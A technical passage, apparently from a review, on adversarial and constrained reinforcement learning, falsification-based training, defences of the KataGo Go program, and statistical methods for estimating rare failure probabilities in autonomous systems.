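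Such a solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes it as the most robust outcome, but typically hard to find in the optimisation problems that arise here. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2020 analysis by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed that RARL can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic rewards, which are about the simplest in control theory. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) changes the game so that one side leads and the other responds, and also restrains the adversary.

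An adversary can also be too strong to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this happens easily because the adversary's best choice in a zero-sum game is almost always the largest disturbance allowed. A robot that falls over in every run gets little practice at walking. Wu and colleagues saw this in a simulated walking robot, whose states during RARL training were mostly low, tilted and nearly motionless.

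Most remedies hold the adversary back. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises its strength on a hand-written schedule. QARL, the method of the bounded-rationality paper, begins with an adversary that acts partly at random and gradually makes it more purposeful. The 2019 driving study adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that it prefers disturbances from which the car can recover. Wu and colleagues' own method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

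$$\bar r = -\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ is zero in safe states and grows as the robot gets into trouble, for example as its torso sinks below a set height. The adversary thus loses reward for keeping the robot in trouble and learns to ease off there.

Training a constrained policy against an adversary that eases off just before a fall may be a poor idea. If cost comes from falling, the policy gets little practice in preventing it. Wu and colleagues measured only reward, so their results do not show whether this is a problem.

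RACER also addresses the overly low reward estimates that adversarial training can cause. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train two critics and use the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating future reward. Disturbances widen the gap between the estimates. If one critic predicts a future reward of 100 and the other 60, the algorithm uses 60, although the average is 80, and the policy may learn to avoid good actions. RACER penalises the squared difference between the two estimates, scaled to the usual size of the rewards.

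To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five training seeds.

| Training method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
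| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

Gradually stronger adversaries did not reliably help. CAT did worse than plain RARL in every task, and QARL did not clearly beat it in any. RACER had the highest average in every task, but with five seeds its lead over the best rival was never more than about one and a half standard errors. The comparison also has no results under attack for a policy trained without an adversary, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training helped. Such a policy earned 261 in Walker-Run, but it was not attacked.

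Even when training converges, the policy may be robust only to the adversary it trained against. One proposal is to train against a population of adversaries and draw a different one for each run, so that the policy cannot specialise against a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues applied this idea to RARL in 2020. A study of Go, described below, also suggests population methods but does not test them.

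### Why one adversary may not be enough for a constraint

A constrained policy has two things to defend. It should earn a high reward under the worst disturbance, and its cost should stay below the threshold under the worst disturbance:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_R(\pi, \bar\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\bar\pi} J_C(\pi, \bar\pi) \le d.$$

The disturbance that lowers reward the most may not be the one that raises cost the most. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* points out that the usual Lagrangian method fails when the two differ, because it has a single adversary optimize a weighted sum of reward and cost.

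Suppose a drone has a cost threshold of 5. A headwind cuts its reward $J_R$ to 400 and leaves its cost $J_C$ at 1. A crosswind leaves the reward at 490 but raises the cost to 20. For an adversary that minimises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, the headwind gives $400 - \lambda$ and the crosswind gives $490 - 20\lambda$, so it selects the headwind whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ is below about 4.7. If training starts with $\lambda = 2$, the policy is trained only on headwinds. Its cost of 1 is below the threshold, so $\lambda$ falls further and the adversary never selects the crosswind. Training ends with an apparent worst-case cost of 1, but the true worst-case cost is 20.

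Starting with a high $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. At $\lambda = 10$ the adversary chooses the crosswind, and the policy learns to handle it. But once the cost is below the threshold, $\lambda$ starts to fall, the adversary goes back to headwinds, and the policy may forget what it learned.

The algorithm in this paper, RHC-UCRL, changes the penalty. It keeps $\lambda$ fixed at a high value and charges only for cost above the threshold:

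$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} \; J_R(\pi, \bar\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi, \bar\pi) - d\big).$$

With $\lambda = 30$, the headwind still scores 400, but the crosswind now scores $490 - 30 \times 15 = 40$, so the adversary chooses the crosswind. Once the policy has reduced its crosswind cost to 5, the penalty vanishes and the adversary attacks the reward instead. If the cost rises above the threshold again, the penalty applies again at full weight. A single adversary therefore attacks the constraint when that lowers the score more, and the reward otherwise. The policy also gains nothing from lowering its cost far below the threshold, whereas a weighted sum with a large fixed weight on cost would reward it for doing so.

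A short calculation shows what a large $\lambda$ achieves. Let $V$ be the worst-case reward of the best policy that meets the constraint against every adversary. That policy never pays a penalty, so it scores $V$. Any policy that beats it must score at least $V$ against every adversary, including the one that raises its cost most. If that adversary pushes the cost above the threshold by $v$, and no run can earn more than $R_{\max}$, then $R_{\max} - \lambda v \ge V$, and so

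$$v \le \frac{R_{\max} - V}{\lambda}.$$

With $R_{\max} = 500$, $V = 400$ and $\lambda = 30$, the overrun is at most 3.3. This bound assumes that the optimiser finds the exact solution and has a correct model of the system's behaviour, which it normally has to learn.

### What RHC-UCRL guarantees

RHC-UCRL learns the system's behaviour as it goes:

1. Fit several neural networks to the runs so far. Each predicts the next state from the present state and the actions of both sides. Where the networks disagree, the model is uncertain.
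2. Choose the policy with the best score against its worst adversary, assuming that everything uncertain turns out as well as the data allow.
3. Choose the adversary that hurts this policy most, assuming that everything uncertain turns out as badly as the data allow.
4. Run the two against each other once, add the results to the data and return to step 1.

Optimism in step 2 leads the policy to try actions with uncertain outcomes, and the results reduce the uncertainty.

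The theorem bounds two running totals, regret and violation. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the best achievable worst-case reward and the chosen policy's worst-case reward. Violation is the sum of the amounts by which the cost exceeds the threshold, and episodes below the threshold do not offset those above it. Under the theorem's assumptions, both totals grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If the total violation were $10\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ episodes, it would be 100 after 100 episodes and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average per episode would fall from 1 to 0.1.

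The assumptions are demanding. The algorithm must be given the reward and cost functions, every run must start in the same state, and the system and both policies must respond smoothly to small changes. There must also be a high probability that the system's true behaviour always lies within the model's error bars. This is hard to ensure with neural networks, although researchers can recalibrate the networks' one-step predictions.

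Even then, the guarantee limits total violations only under the adversary chosen in step 3 of each episode, not under the worst possible one. The bound also contains a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. If the system does not damp out small differences, $C$ is at least 2, so the factor is at least 1,024 for ten steps and at least $10^{60}$ for 200. This makes the bound too loose to show how many episodes a realistic task would need.

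The experiments cover two small tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole while the adversary disturbs the velocities of both, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, with a threshold of 30. RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the threshold. An older algorithm without a constraint exceeded the threshold after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. The other task, a swinging pendulum, gave a similar result, except that the unconstrained algorithm earned more reward. An algorithm that ignores cost is likely to exceed a cost limit, so a Lagrangian method with one adversary would have been a much better comparison. The paper argues that this method fails, but the experiments don't include it, nor do they test against a newly trained adversary.

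The paper describes itself as the first work on safety-constrained reinforcement learning against an explicit adversary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) had already drawn on two-player zero-sum games, so any novelty is probably in the guarantees.

Most other work on robust constrained Markov decision processes replaces the learning opponent with an assumption that the true transition probabilities lie somewhere in a set around a known model, and requires the policy to meet its constraint for every member of the set. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Yue Wang, Fei Miao and Shaofeng Zou showed in 2022 that the Lagrangian method generally loses its theoretical basis here too, because the worst member of the set depends on the policy. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using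 the epigraph form. Their algorithm essentially sets a target for the reward, checks whether some policy can reach it within all the limits, and then adjusts the target. This takes a lot of computation, and in 2025 Ganguly and colleagues found a version that takes less and needs no repeated search over targets.

A fixed set of models works well for errors in a simulator's physics but less well for disturbances from other drivers, which depend on how the policy behaves. If a car merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up and close the gap.

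### Training constrained policies on false readings

Liu and colleagues used the same approach against observation attacks. They trained policies on runs in which either their cost-maximising or their reward-maximising attack falsified the readings throughout. The policy had to keep its cost below the threshold while under attack. They increased the perturbation budget gradually, because a strong attack at the start would have kept the policy from exploring.

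The table compares the results with undefended policies. "Reward" is the ordinary reward without an attack, and the cost threshold is 5.

| Task | Undefended: reward | Trained on cost attack: reward | Cost under cost attack | Cost under reward attack | Trained on reward attack: reward | Cost under cost attack | Cost under reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 0 | 0.02 | 498 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
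| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 226 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 596 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 0.9 | 11.2 | 358 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Training a policy against its adversary greatly reduced its cost under attack. In Car-Circle, training on the cost attack cut the cost under that attack from 39 to 1.4. In Car-Run, where both attacks had raised the cost to 184, it fell to almost zero. Training also reduced ordinary reward, by between 10 per cent (Car-Run) and 56 per cent (Drone-Circle).

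Policies trained on the cost attack met the threshold under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the reward attack in five. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy which meets its threshold under the true maximum-cost attack meets it under every attack with the same budget, so the attack used in training was not the true maximum in those five tasks.

Training on the reward attack was, if anything, the better choice. Policies trained this way exceeded the threshold under one attack or the other in only three tasks, by less than 2 each time. This may be because the reward attack pulls a policy towards the high-reward but unsafe behaviour that the constraint is meant to prevent.

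Defences that needed less computation did much worse. Training on random noise left the Car-Run cost at 184 under both attacks. Liu and colleagues also adapted a defence from ordinary reinforcement learning that trains a policy to keep its actions steady when its readings change slightly. In Car-Circle, the cost attack raised this policy's cost to 126, compared with 39 for a policy with no defence.

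### Training on counterexamples

A falsification tool can replace the adversary. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the policy drives a car that follows another on a straight motorway. It first trains for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because introducing one early slows learning. The researchers then regularly search for ways of driving the lead car that make the policy crash or reverse, and use the results as new training scenarios. The starting gap always gives the following car enough room to stop.

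Ten policies were trained with each method, for a braking assistant and for adaptive cruise control. The table gives the share of 28,037 test scenarios that ended in a collision. The lead car followed recordings of German motorway traffic in half of the tests and accelerated at random in the rest.

| Training | Braking: recorded | Braking: random | Cruise control: recorded | Cruise control: random |
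|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| RARL | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

In recorded traffic, the braking assistant has about 1,290 collisions per policy when trained with no adversary, 760 with RARL and 4 with falsification.

The researchers attribute the gap to the RARL adversary being trained to minimise reward, since low reward need not mean danger. This may be right for cruise control, where the policy also loses reward for driving too slowly. It does not fit the braking assistant, which was penalised only for crashing or reversing, so low reward and danger were the same thing. A likelier reason is that the falsifier minimised a robustness value, which distinguished near misses from safe runs, while the RARL adversary received no reward until the car crashed or reversed. The RARL adversary also had only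 one round of training for every ten of the policy's. With a better reward and more training, it might have closed much of the gap.

These tests show that training on counterexamples makes a policy safer in ordinary and random traffic. But the researchers did not report how often the falsifier could still make the finished policies crash.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to steer a vessel on the open sea, where it has to give way to another vessel under the international collision rules. If the two stay on a collision course for 60 seconds, the policy's vessel must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be clear of the collision course within 150. A vessel that never meets another satisfies this rule trivially, so the search first looks for a situation in which the rule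 applies, and only then for a violation. The other vessel has to obey its own rules, so that any violation found is the fault of the policy under training.

The researchers ran the search with three optimisers and got similar results. The ranges in the table cover all three. The falsifying scenarios come from the searches run during training.

| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained with falsification |
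|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: obeyed the rule when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Random scenarios: broke the rule, share of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Random scenarios: reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Falsifying scenarios: obeyed the rule when it applied | 36% | 72–73% |
| Falsifying scenarios: broke the rule, share of all runs | 42% | 13% |

Müller and colleagues emphasise the improvement in rule compliance from 78 to about 90 per cent. But the share of random runs with a violation hardly changed, because the vessels trained with falsification much more often got into situations where the rule applied, in 33 to 38 per cent of runs instead of 21. An average-cost constraint would count violations per run, and by that measure the gain in ordinary conditions was small. The vessels also reached their goal far less often, which is a reason to measure a policy's ordinary performance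 again after retraining it on its failures.

The improvement on the falsifying scenarios is much larger, but the comparison favours the policies that did well on them. The scenarios came from those policies' training pools, so some of the policies had practised on some of the test cases. They still broke the rule more than a quarter of the time when it applied.

### The Go defences

The most thorough attempt to repair a policy in this way was made on KataGo, the Go program that lost to an adversary which surrounded and captured a large ring of its stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and judged each by training new attackers against the finished program.

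From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the ring attack. The version trained this way never lost to the original attacker.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. For the third defence, they trained a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. The new program uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

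| Defence | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
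| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood the new attackers. Most of these attackers still won by capturing a ring and varied only its size or the stones inside it. A human player hardly notices the difference, but the program had learned to defend against particular rings, not rings in general. In the "gift" attack, by contrast, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture.

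The defences did make attacks harder. The original attacker had won 97 per cent of games against a program that examined 4,096 positions per move, whereas the separately trained attacker in the table won no more than 4 per cent at that level. Still, the attackers took much less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The gift attacker took 6 per cent as much as its victim, the separately trained attacker less than 5 per cent, and the ninth attacker 26 per cent.

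Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks, so a program can train on many more of them.

### Retesting after a repair

After nine rounds of adversarial training, the defended Go program beat every earlier attacker but still lost to two new ones. Replaying old attacks is therefore not enough to test a retrained policy. A tester has to freeze the policy and search for new attacks, as Pinto and colleagues did in 2017 when they trained new adversaries against their finished policies.

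One new search may not be enough. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the Go arms race, the attacker did fairly poorly against the program it was trained to beat. A tester who stopped there might have declared the defence a success. But the ninth attacker beat all those versions, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Starting several searches from different points reduces this risk. The gift attack, for instance, came from an attacker that restarted from an early stage of training, before it had fully specialised in rings.

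It is unclear how far the Go results apply to constrained policies. A Go opponent may play any legal move for a whole game, while an observation attack must stay within a small perturbation budget, which should make the constrained policy easier to defend. But Go is the easier case in other ways. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because the programs are far stronger than any human and because playing well does not conflict with being robust. Constrained policies do face that conflict, as the lost reward in Liu and colleagues' results shows.

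The natural next test for the defended policies of Liu and colleagues would be an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, with the policy's cost as its reward. Their main comparison recomputed the attacks for each finished policy, but it used the same methods that had already missed the worst case on undefended policies. The highest average cost that either attack achieved against the Car-Circle policies trained on the reward attack was 2.2. A trained adversary with the same perturbation budget might well achieve more.

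## From found failures to a failure probability

Whether a policy meets an average-cost constraint depends on how often it fails in normal operation. The number of failures a search finds does not measure this rate, because the search picks disturbances to cause failures, as it did in the tests of the commercial truck planner.

The likelihood of the most likely failure doesn't give the failure probability either. In the earlier four-disturbance example, where the system fails if disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 add up to at least 4, the most likely failure has a density of 0.0034, while the failure probability is 0.023. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it changes with the units. If the tester records the same disturbances in units ten times as large, each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the density becomes 34, but the failure probability stays the same.

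Lee and colleagues gave a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one aircraft failure. This is the density of a single exact sequence of pilot movements, whereas the failure probability sums the contributions of every sequence that ends in a failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake such densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

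### Importance sampling

A tester can make failures common and then correct for having done so. Instead of drawing disturbances from the disturbance model $p$, draw them from another distribution $q$, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\, p(x)\, dx = \int \mathbf{1}_F(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}_F(x)\, w(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

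Here $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The tester averages the weights $w$ over all runs, counting each safe run as zero. If the proposal makes a failure a hundred times as likely as it is under the true distribution, that failure gets a weight of 1/100. The average is correct in expectation for any proposal that can produce every possible failure.

In the four-disturbance example, if the proposal shifts the mean of each disturbance from 0 to 1, the sum $S$ averages 4, so half the runs fail. Each failing run is counted with weight $w = e^{2-S}$, and the other runs count as zero. For example, a run with disturbances of 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 has a sum of 5 and a weight of $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Over many runs, the average approaches the true failure probability of 0.023. Plain sampling needs about 4,300 runs to reach a standard error of a tenth of that value, while the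 shifted proposal needs about 230, or 18 times fewer.

The shift to 1 comes from the most likely failure. The ideal proposal is the disturbance model restricted to failures and rescaled so that its total probability is 1. Every run drawn from it would fail and have the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$, so one run would give the exact answer. Writing down this proposal requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, but Lipkis and Agogino point out that adaptive stress testing searches for its peak. A tester can therefore centre a proposal on the failure it returns.

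The same weights give the average cost if the run's total cost $C$ replaces the indicator, so $J_C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[w\,C]$. If each failure in the example costs 10 and other runs cost nothing, the average is 0.23. A real policy often has small costs in ordinary runs, and a proposal aimed at failures gives poor estimates of these because it rarely samples such runs. Half of all normal runs have a sum of 0 or less, but only 2.3 per cent do under the shifted proposal. Plain sampling is better for estimating the ordinary costs, with importance sampling used only for the rare, high-cost runs.

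### A proposal that misses a failure

Suppose the system also fails when the disturbances add up to −4 or less, and the tester doesn't know it. The failure probability is now 0.046. The shifted proposal still produces mostly sums around +4, and reaches −4 or less about once in 32,000 runs. After 1,000 runs the tester will very probably have an estimate near 0.023, with a standard error of 0.001 and a 95 per cent confidence interval well below the true value.

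The method is still correct on average, but only because a rare sample includes a run that reaches −4. Such a run has a weight of at least 403, and about 720 on average, so a single one among 1,000 runs would raise the estimate to about 0.74. Before that happens, the standard error does not reveal the problem, because the tester computes it from the same runs that missed the failure.

One protection is to draw some of the runs from the disturbance model itself. If 10 per cent are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, and 1,000 runs have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one failure on the unexpected side. This works here because the missed failure is fairly common. It wouldn't help with a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

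If the tester knows both failures, the proposal can mix two shifted distributions. Lipkis and Agogino caution that the sampler must pick one of them at the start of each run and use it throughout. Picking again at every step would mix pushes of +1 and −1, which mostly cancel out.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Training a policy produces earlier, worse versions that fail more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these versions to build a proposal distribution. They studied two kinds of policy trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing, starting from one of 60 million poses, and failed if the humanoid fell.

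The humanoid policy trained for about 300,000 episodes and afterwards fell about once in 110,000. Random testing would need more episodes than the training did to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. Running the finished policy for another 300,000 episodes would produce only two or three falls, which is too few to train a failure predictor.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network on records from the later part of the policy's training. The network takes the starting condition $x$, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the policy's actions, and predicts the chance of failure, $f(x)$. To find a failure, their method draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the policy only on the one with the highest $f(x)$, and repeats until the policy fails.

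Estimating the failure probability takes more care, because the same start can lead to a fall in one run and not in the next. With a proposal $q$, the variance of the estimate depends on

$$\int \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\, dx,$$

which is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root matters. Take two equally common starts, one with a 4 per cent chance of failure and the other with 1 per cent. The best proposal draws the first twice as often as the second. Drawing it four times as often, in proportion to the risk, gives exactly the same variance as drawing both equally, because the rare failures from the second start then carry too much weight.

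Sampling from this proposal takes little computation. The program draws a start from the normal distribution of starts, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the simulator only on the starts it keeps. For the searches, the table gives medians over five policies. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for a 95 per cent chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value.

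| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure: random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure: with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 | 3,100 |
| Episodes to estimate the probability: random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the probability: with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time with random sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The gains in estimation are much smaller, about 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate must cover all the important kinds of bad start in the right proportions, while a search only has to find one bad start.

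Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between policies, comparing 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor rule.

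This approach assumes that old and new versions of the policy fail in similar ways. The predictor has to be right about which starts are worse than others, but it can misjudge how often the final policy fails, because multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the proposal unchanged. A simpler method that only reran the starts behind failures in training shows the danger of relying on past failures. It found no failures for one humanoid policy, which had learned to handle those particular poses but still fell from others.

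A constrained policy could violate the assumption more severely. Early in Lagrangian training, while the multiplier on the cost is small, a car may fail by driving too fast. The finished policy may drive slowly and fail only when a false reading makes it stop in the wrong place. A predictor trained on the fast crashes would give a low value to the starts that lead to these later failures, and the estimate would be too low with a small standard error.

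Uesato and colleagues offer two safeguards. Their humanoid predictor assigns higher failure probabilities to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run plain random sampling alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of simulation. They checked their own estimates against up to 20 million random episodes, which would take too long with a slow simulator.

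If a catastrophic run has a cost of 1 and every other run a cost of 0, the failure probability is the policy's average cost per run in a constrained Markov decision process. But training methods such as constrained policy optimisation rely on frequent nonzero costs, and here the policy might train for 100,000 episodes between one catastrophic run and the next.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting needs neither earlier versions nor a formula for the proposal. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. In the four-disturbance example, half of all runs have a sum above 0. Of those, 31.7 per cent have a sum above 2, and of those, 14.3 per cent reach 4. Multiplying these fractions gives the failure probability, $0.5 \times 0.317 \times 0.143 \approx 0.023$.

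The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the disturbance model and sort them by a safety score, such as the miss distance or a robustness value.
2. Discard the safest part of the batch, for example half, and record the fraction that remains.
3. Refill the batch with copies of the remaining runs.
4. Change the disturbances in each copy slightly and at random several times, undoing any change that takes the run back above the current level. A further acceptance rule keeps likely disturbances more common than unlikely ones.
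5. Repeat until the level reaches failure, then multiply the recorded fractions.

For a failure probability of one in a million, halving takes 20 rounds. With batches of 1,000 and ten random changes per copy, those rounds require about 100,000 simulations. If the changes make the copies effectively independent, the standard error is about 14 per cent of the true value. Plain sampling would need 50 million simulations for the same precision.

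Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with neural-network vision. Their simulated motorway had five other vehicles, and the disturbance model covered the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. A run lasted at most 10 seconds and failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

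They estimated about one failure in 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles. For events rarer than one in 1,000, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling. For more common events, plain sampling was better. They then trained a generative model on the failures found by splitting and used it as a proposal for importance sampling, which cut the variance about a hundredfold, even counting the runs spent on splitting. The reference value came from 160,000 plain runs, which at this rate contain only about 16 failures, so its own standard error is about 25 per cent.

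The failures fell into four groups, defined by weather (sun or rain) and relative speed (low or high). Rain was about twice as likely to be the cause as direct sunlight. In one sunlit crash, the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner handled this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. The 1,250-mile figure is for OpenPilot without a driver to take over and without radar, which most cars equipped with OpenPilot had but the simulator could not model.

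Splitting can also miss failures. Norden and colleagues note that the number of runs and the quality of the random changes limit what it finds. It also depends on the score. A landing that one bad altimeter reading would turn into a crash may look safe until that reading occurs, so the algorithm may discard it in the first round. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with robustness values from signal temporal logic, so that testers can apply it to traffic rules. The paper argues for splitting on the grounds that proposals learned during the test are not guaranteed to converge and can produce estimates with unbounded error.

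### Sampling the whole range of failures

A fixed proposal, such as a shift of 1 at every step, does not adapt to what happens during the run. Lipkis and Agogino replaced it with a failure policy, which takes the current state and returns the most likely disturbance that leads to failure from there. They tested it on an aircraft that drifts towards a runway for ten steps without steering and fails if gusts carry it too far to either side. The policy learned to push the aircraft further from the centre-line on whichever side it was, so it covered failures on both sides.

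The true failure probability is $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$, so plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to see one failure. Lipkis and Agogino trained the policy for 25,000 episodes, then sampled ten million runs with gusts scattered around the ones it chose. They estimated a probability of $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. This is within one standard error of the true value, but they report that incompletely trained policies consistently produce underestimates.

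The error may also be large because the method changed the gusts but drew the starting positions from their normal distribution. About half of the failure probability in this system comes from starts at least 5.3 standard deviations off the centre-line, which occur about once in ten million draws. The estimate therefore probably rested on a handful of runs. A proposal that also shifted the starting positions should do much better.

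In their survey, Corso and colleagues give the ideal rule for a sampler that acts step by step:

$$q(x \mid s) \propto p(x \mid s)\, h(s'),$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to", $s'$ is the state that disturbance $x$ leads to, and $h(s')$ is the chance of failure from there. Suppose calm air has a probability of 0.9 and leads to a state with a failure chance of 0.001, while a gust has a probability of 0.1 and leads to a failure chance of 0.05. The products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so the sampler should choose the gust 85 per cent of the time. The rule requires the failure chance from every state, which nobody knows exactly, but a rough approximation can serve as a proposal, and the weights correct for its errors.

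Other methods try to learn the restricted distribution. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats this as Bayesian inference, in effect with the disturbance model as the prior and failure as the observation. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances for any given robustness value. Training starts with ordinary runs. Each round then generates disturbances for robustness values closer to failure, simulates them and retrains the model on the worse results, until the threshold for selecting those results reaches failure.

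The study had an unusually large sample of true failures to compare with. For a simulated lunar lander, collecting about 1,000 failures took two billion random runs, or 520 days on one processor core, and gave a failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. For an F-16's ground-avoidance system, the probability was $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. In the table, "coverage" is the share of true failures with at least one generated run close to them.

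| Method | Lander: generated runs that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: generated runs that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 | 69% | 0.98 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 41% | 0.002 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | none | 42% | 0.34 |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most reliably but covered 3 per cent of the ways it fails. The diffusion model's coverage is impressive for 100,000 simulations, since plain sampling would most likely find no lander failures in that many. But the study doesn't estimate a failure probability from its samples, which would require weighting each generated sequence using its density under the diffusion model. The training also applies no likelihood weights, so an error in the proportions in one round can carry over into the next.

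### DiffTilt

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, connect diffusion models to importance sampling more directly. They train one diffusion model on random inputs together with the runs that those inputs produce. For each requirement they then "tilt" its distribution towards failure:

$$p_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\beta S(z)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

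Here $z$ is an input with its run, $S$ is a learned score that is higher for runs closer to failure, $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The four-disturbance proposal is the case where the score is the sum of the disturbances and $\beta$ is 1. Tilting then shifts the mean of each disturbance from 0 to 1.

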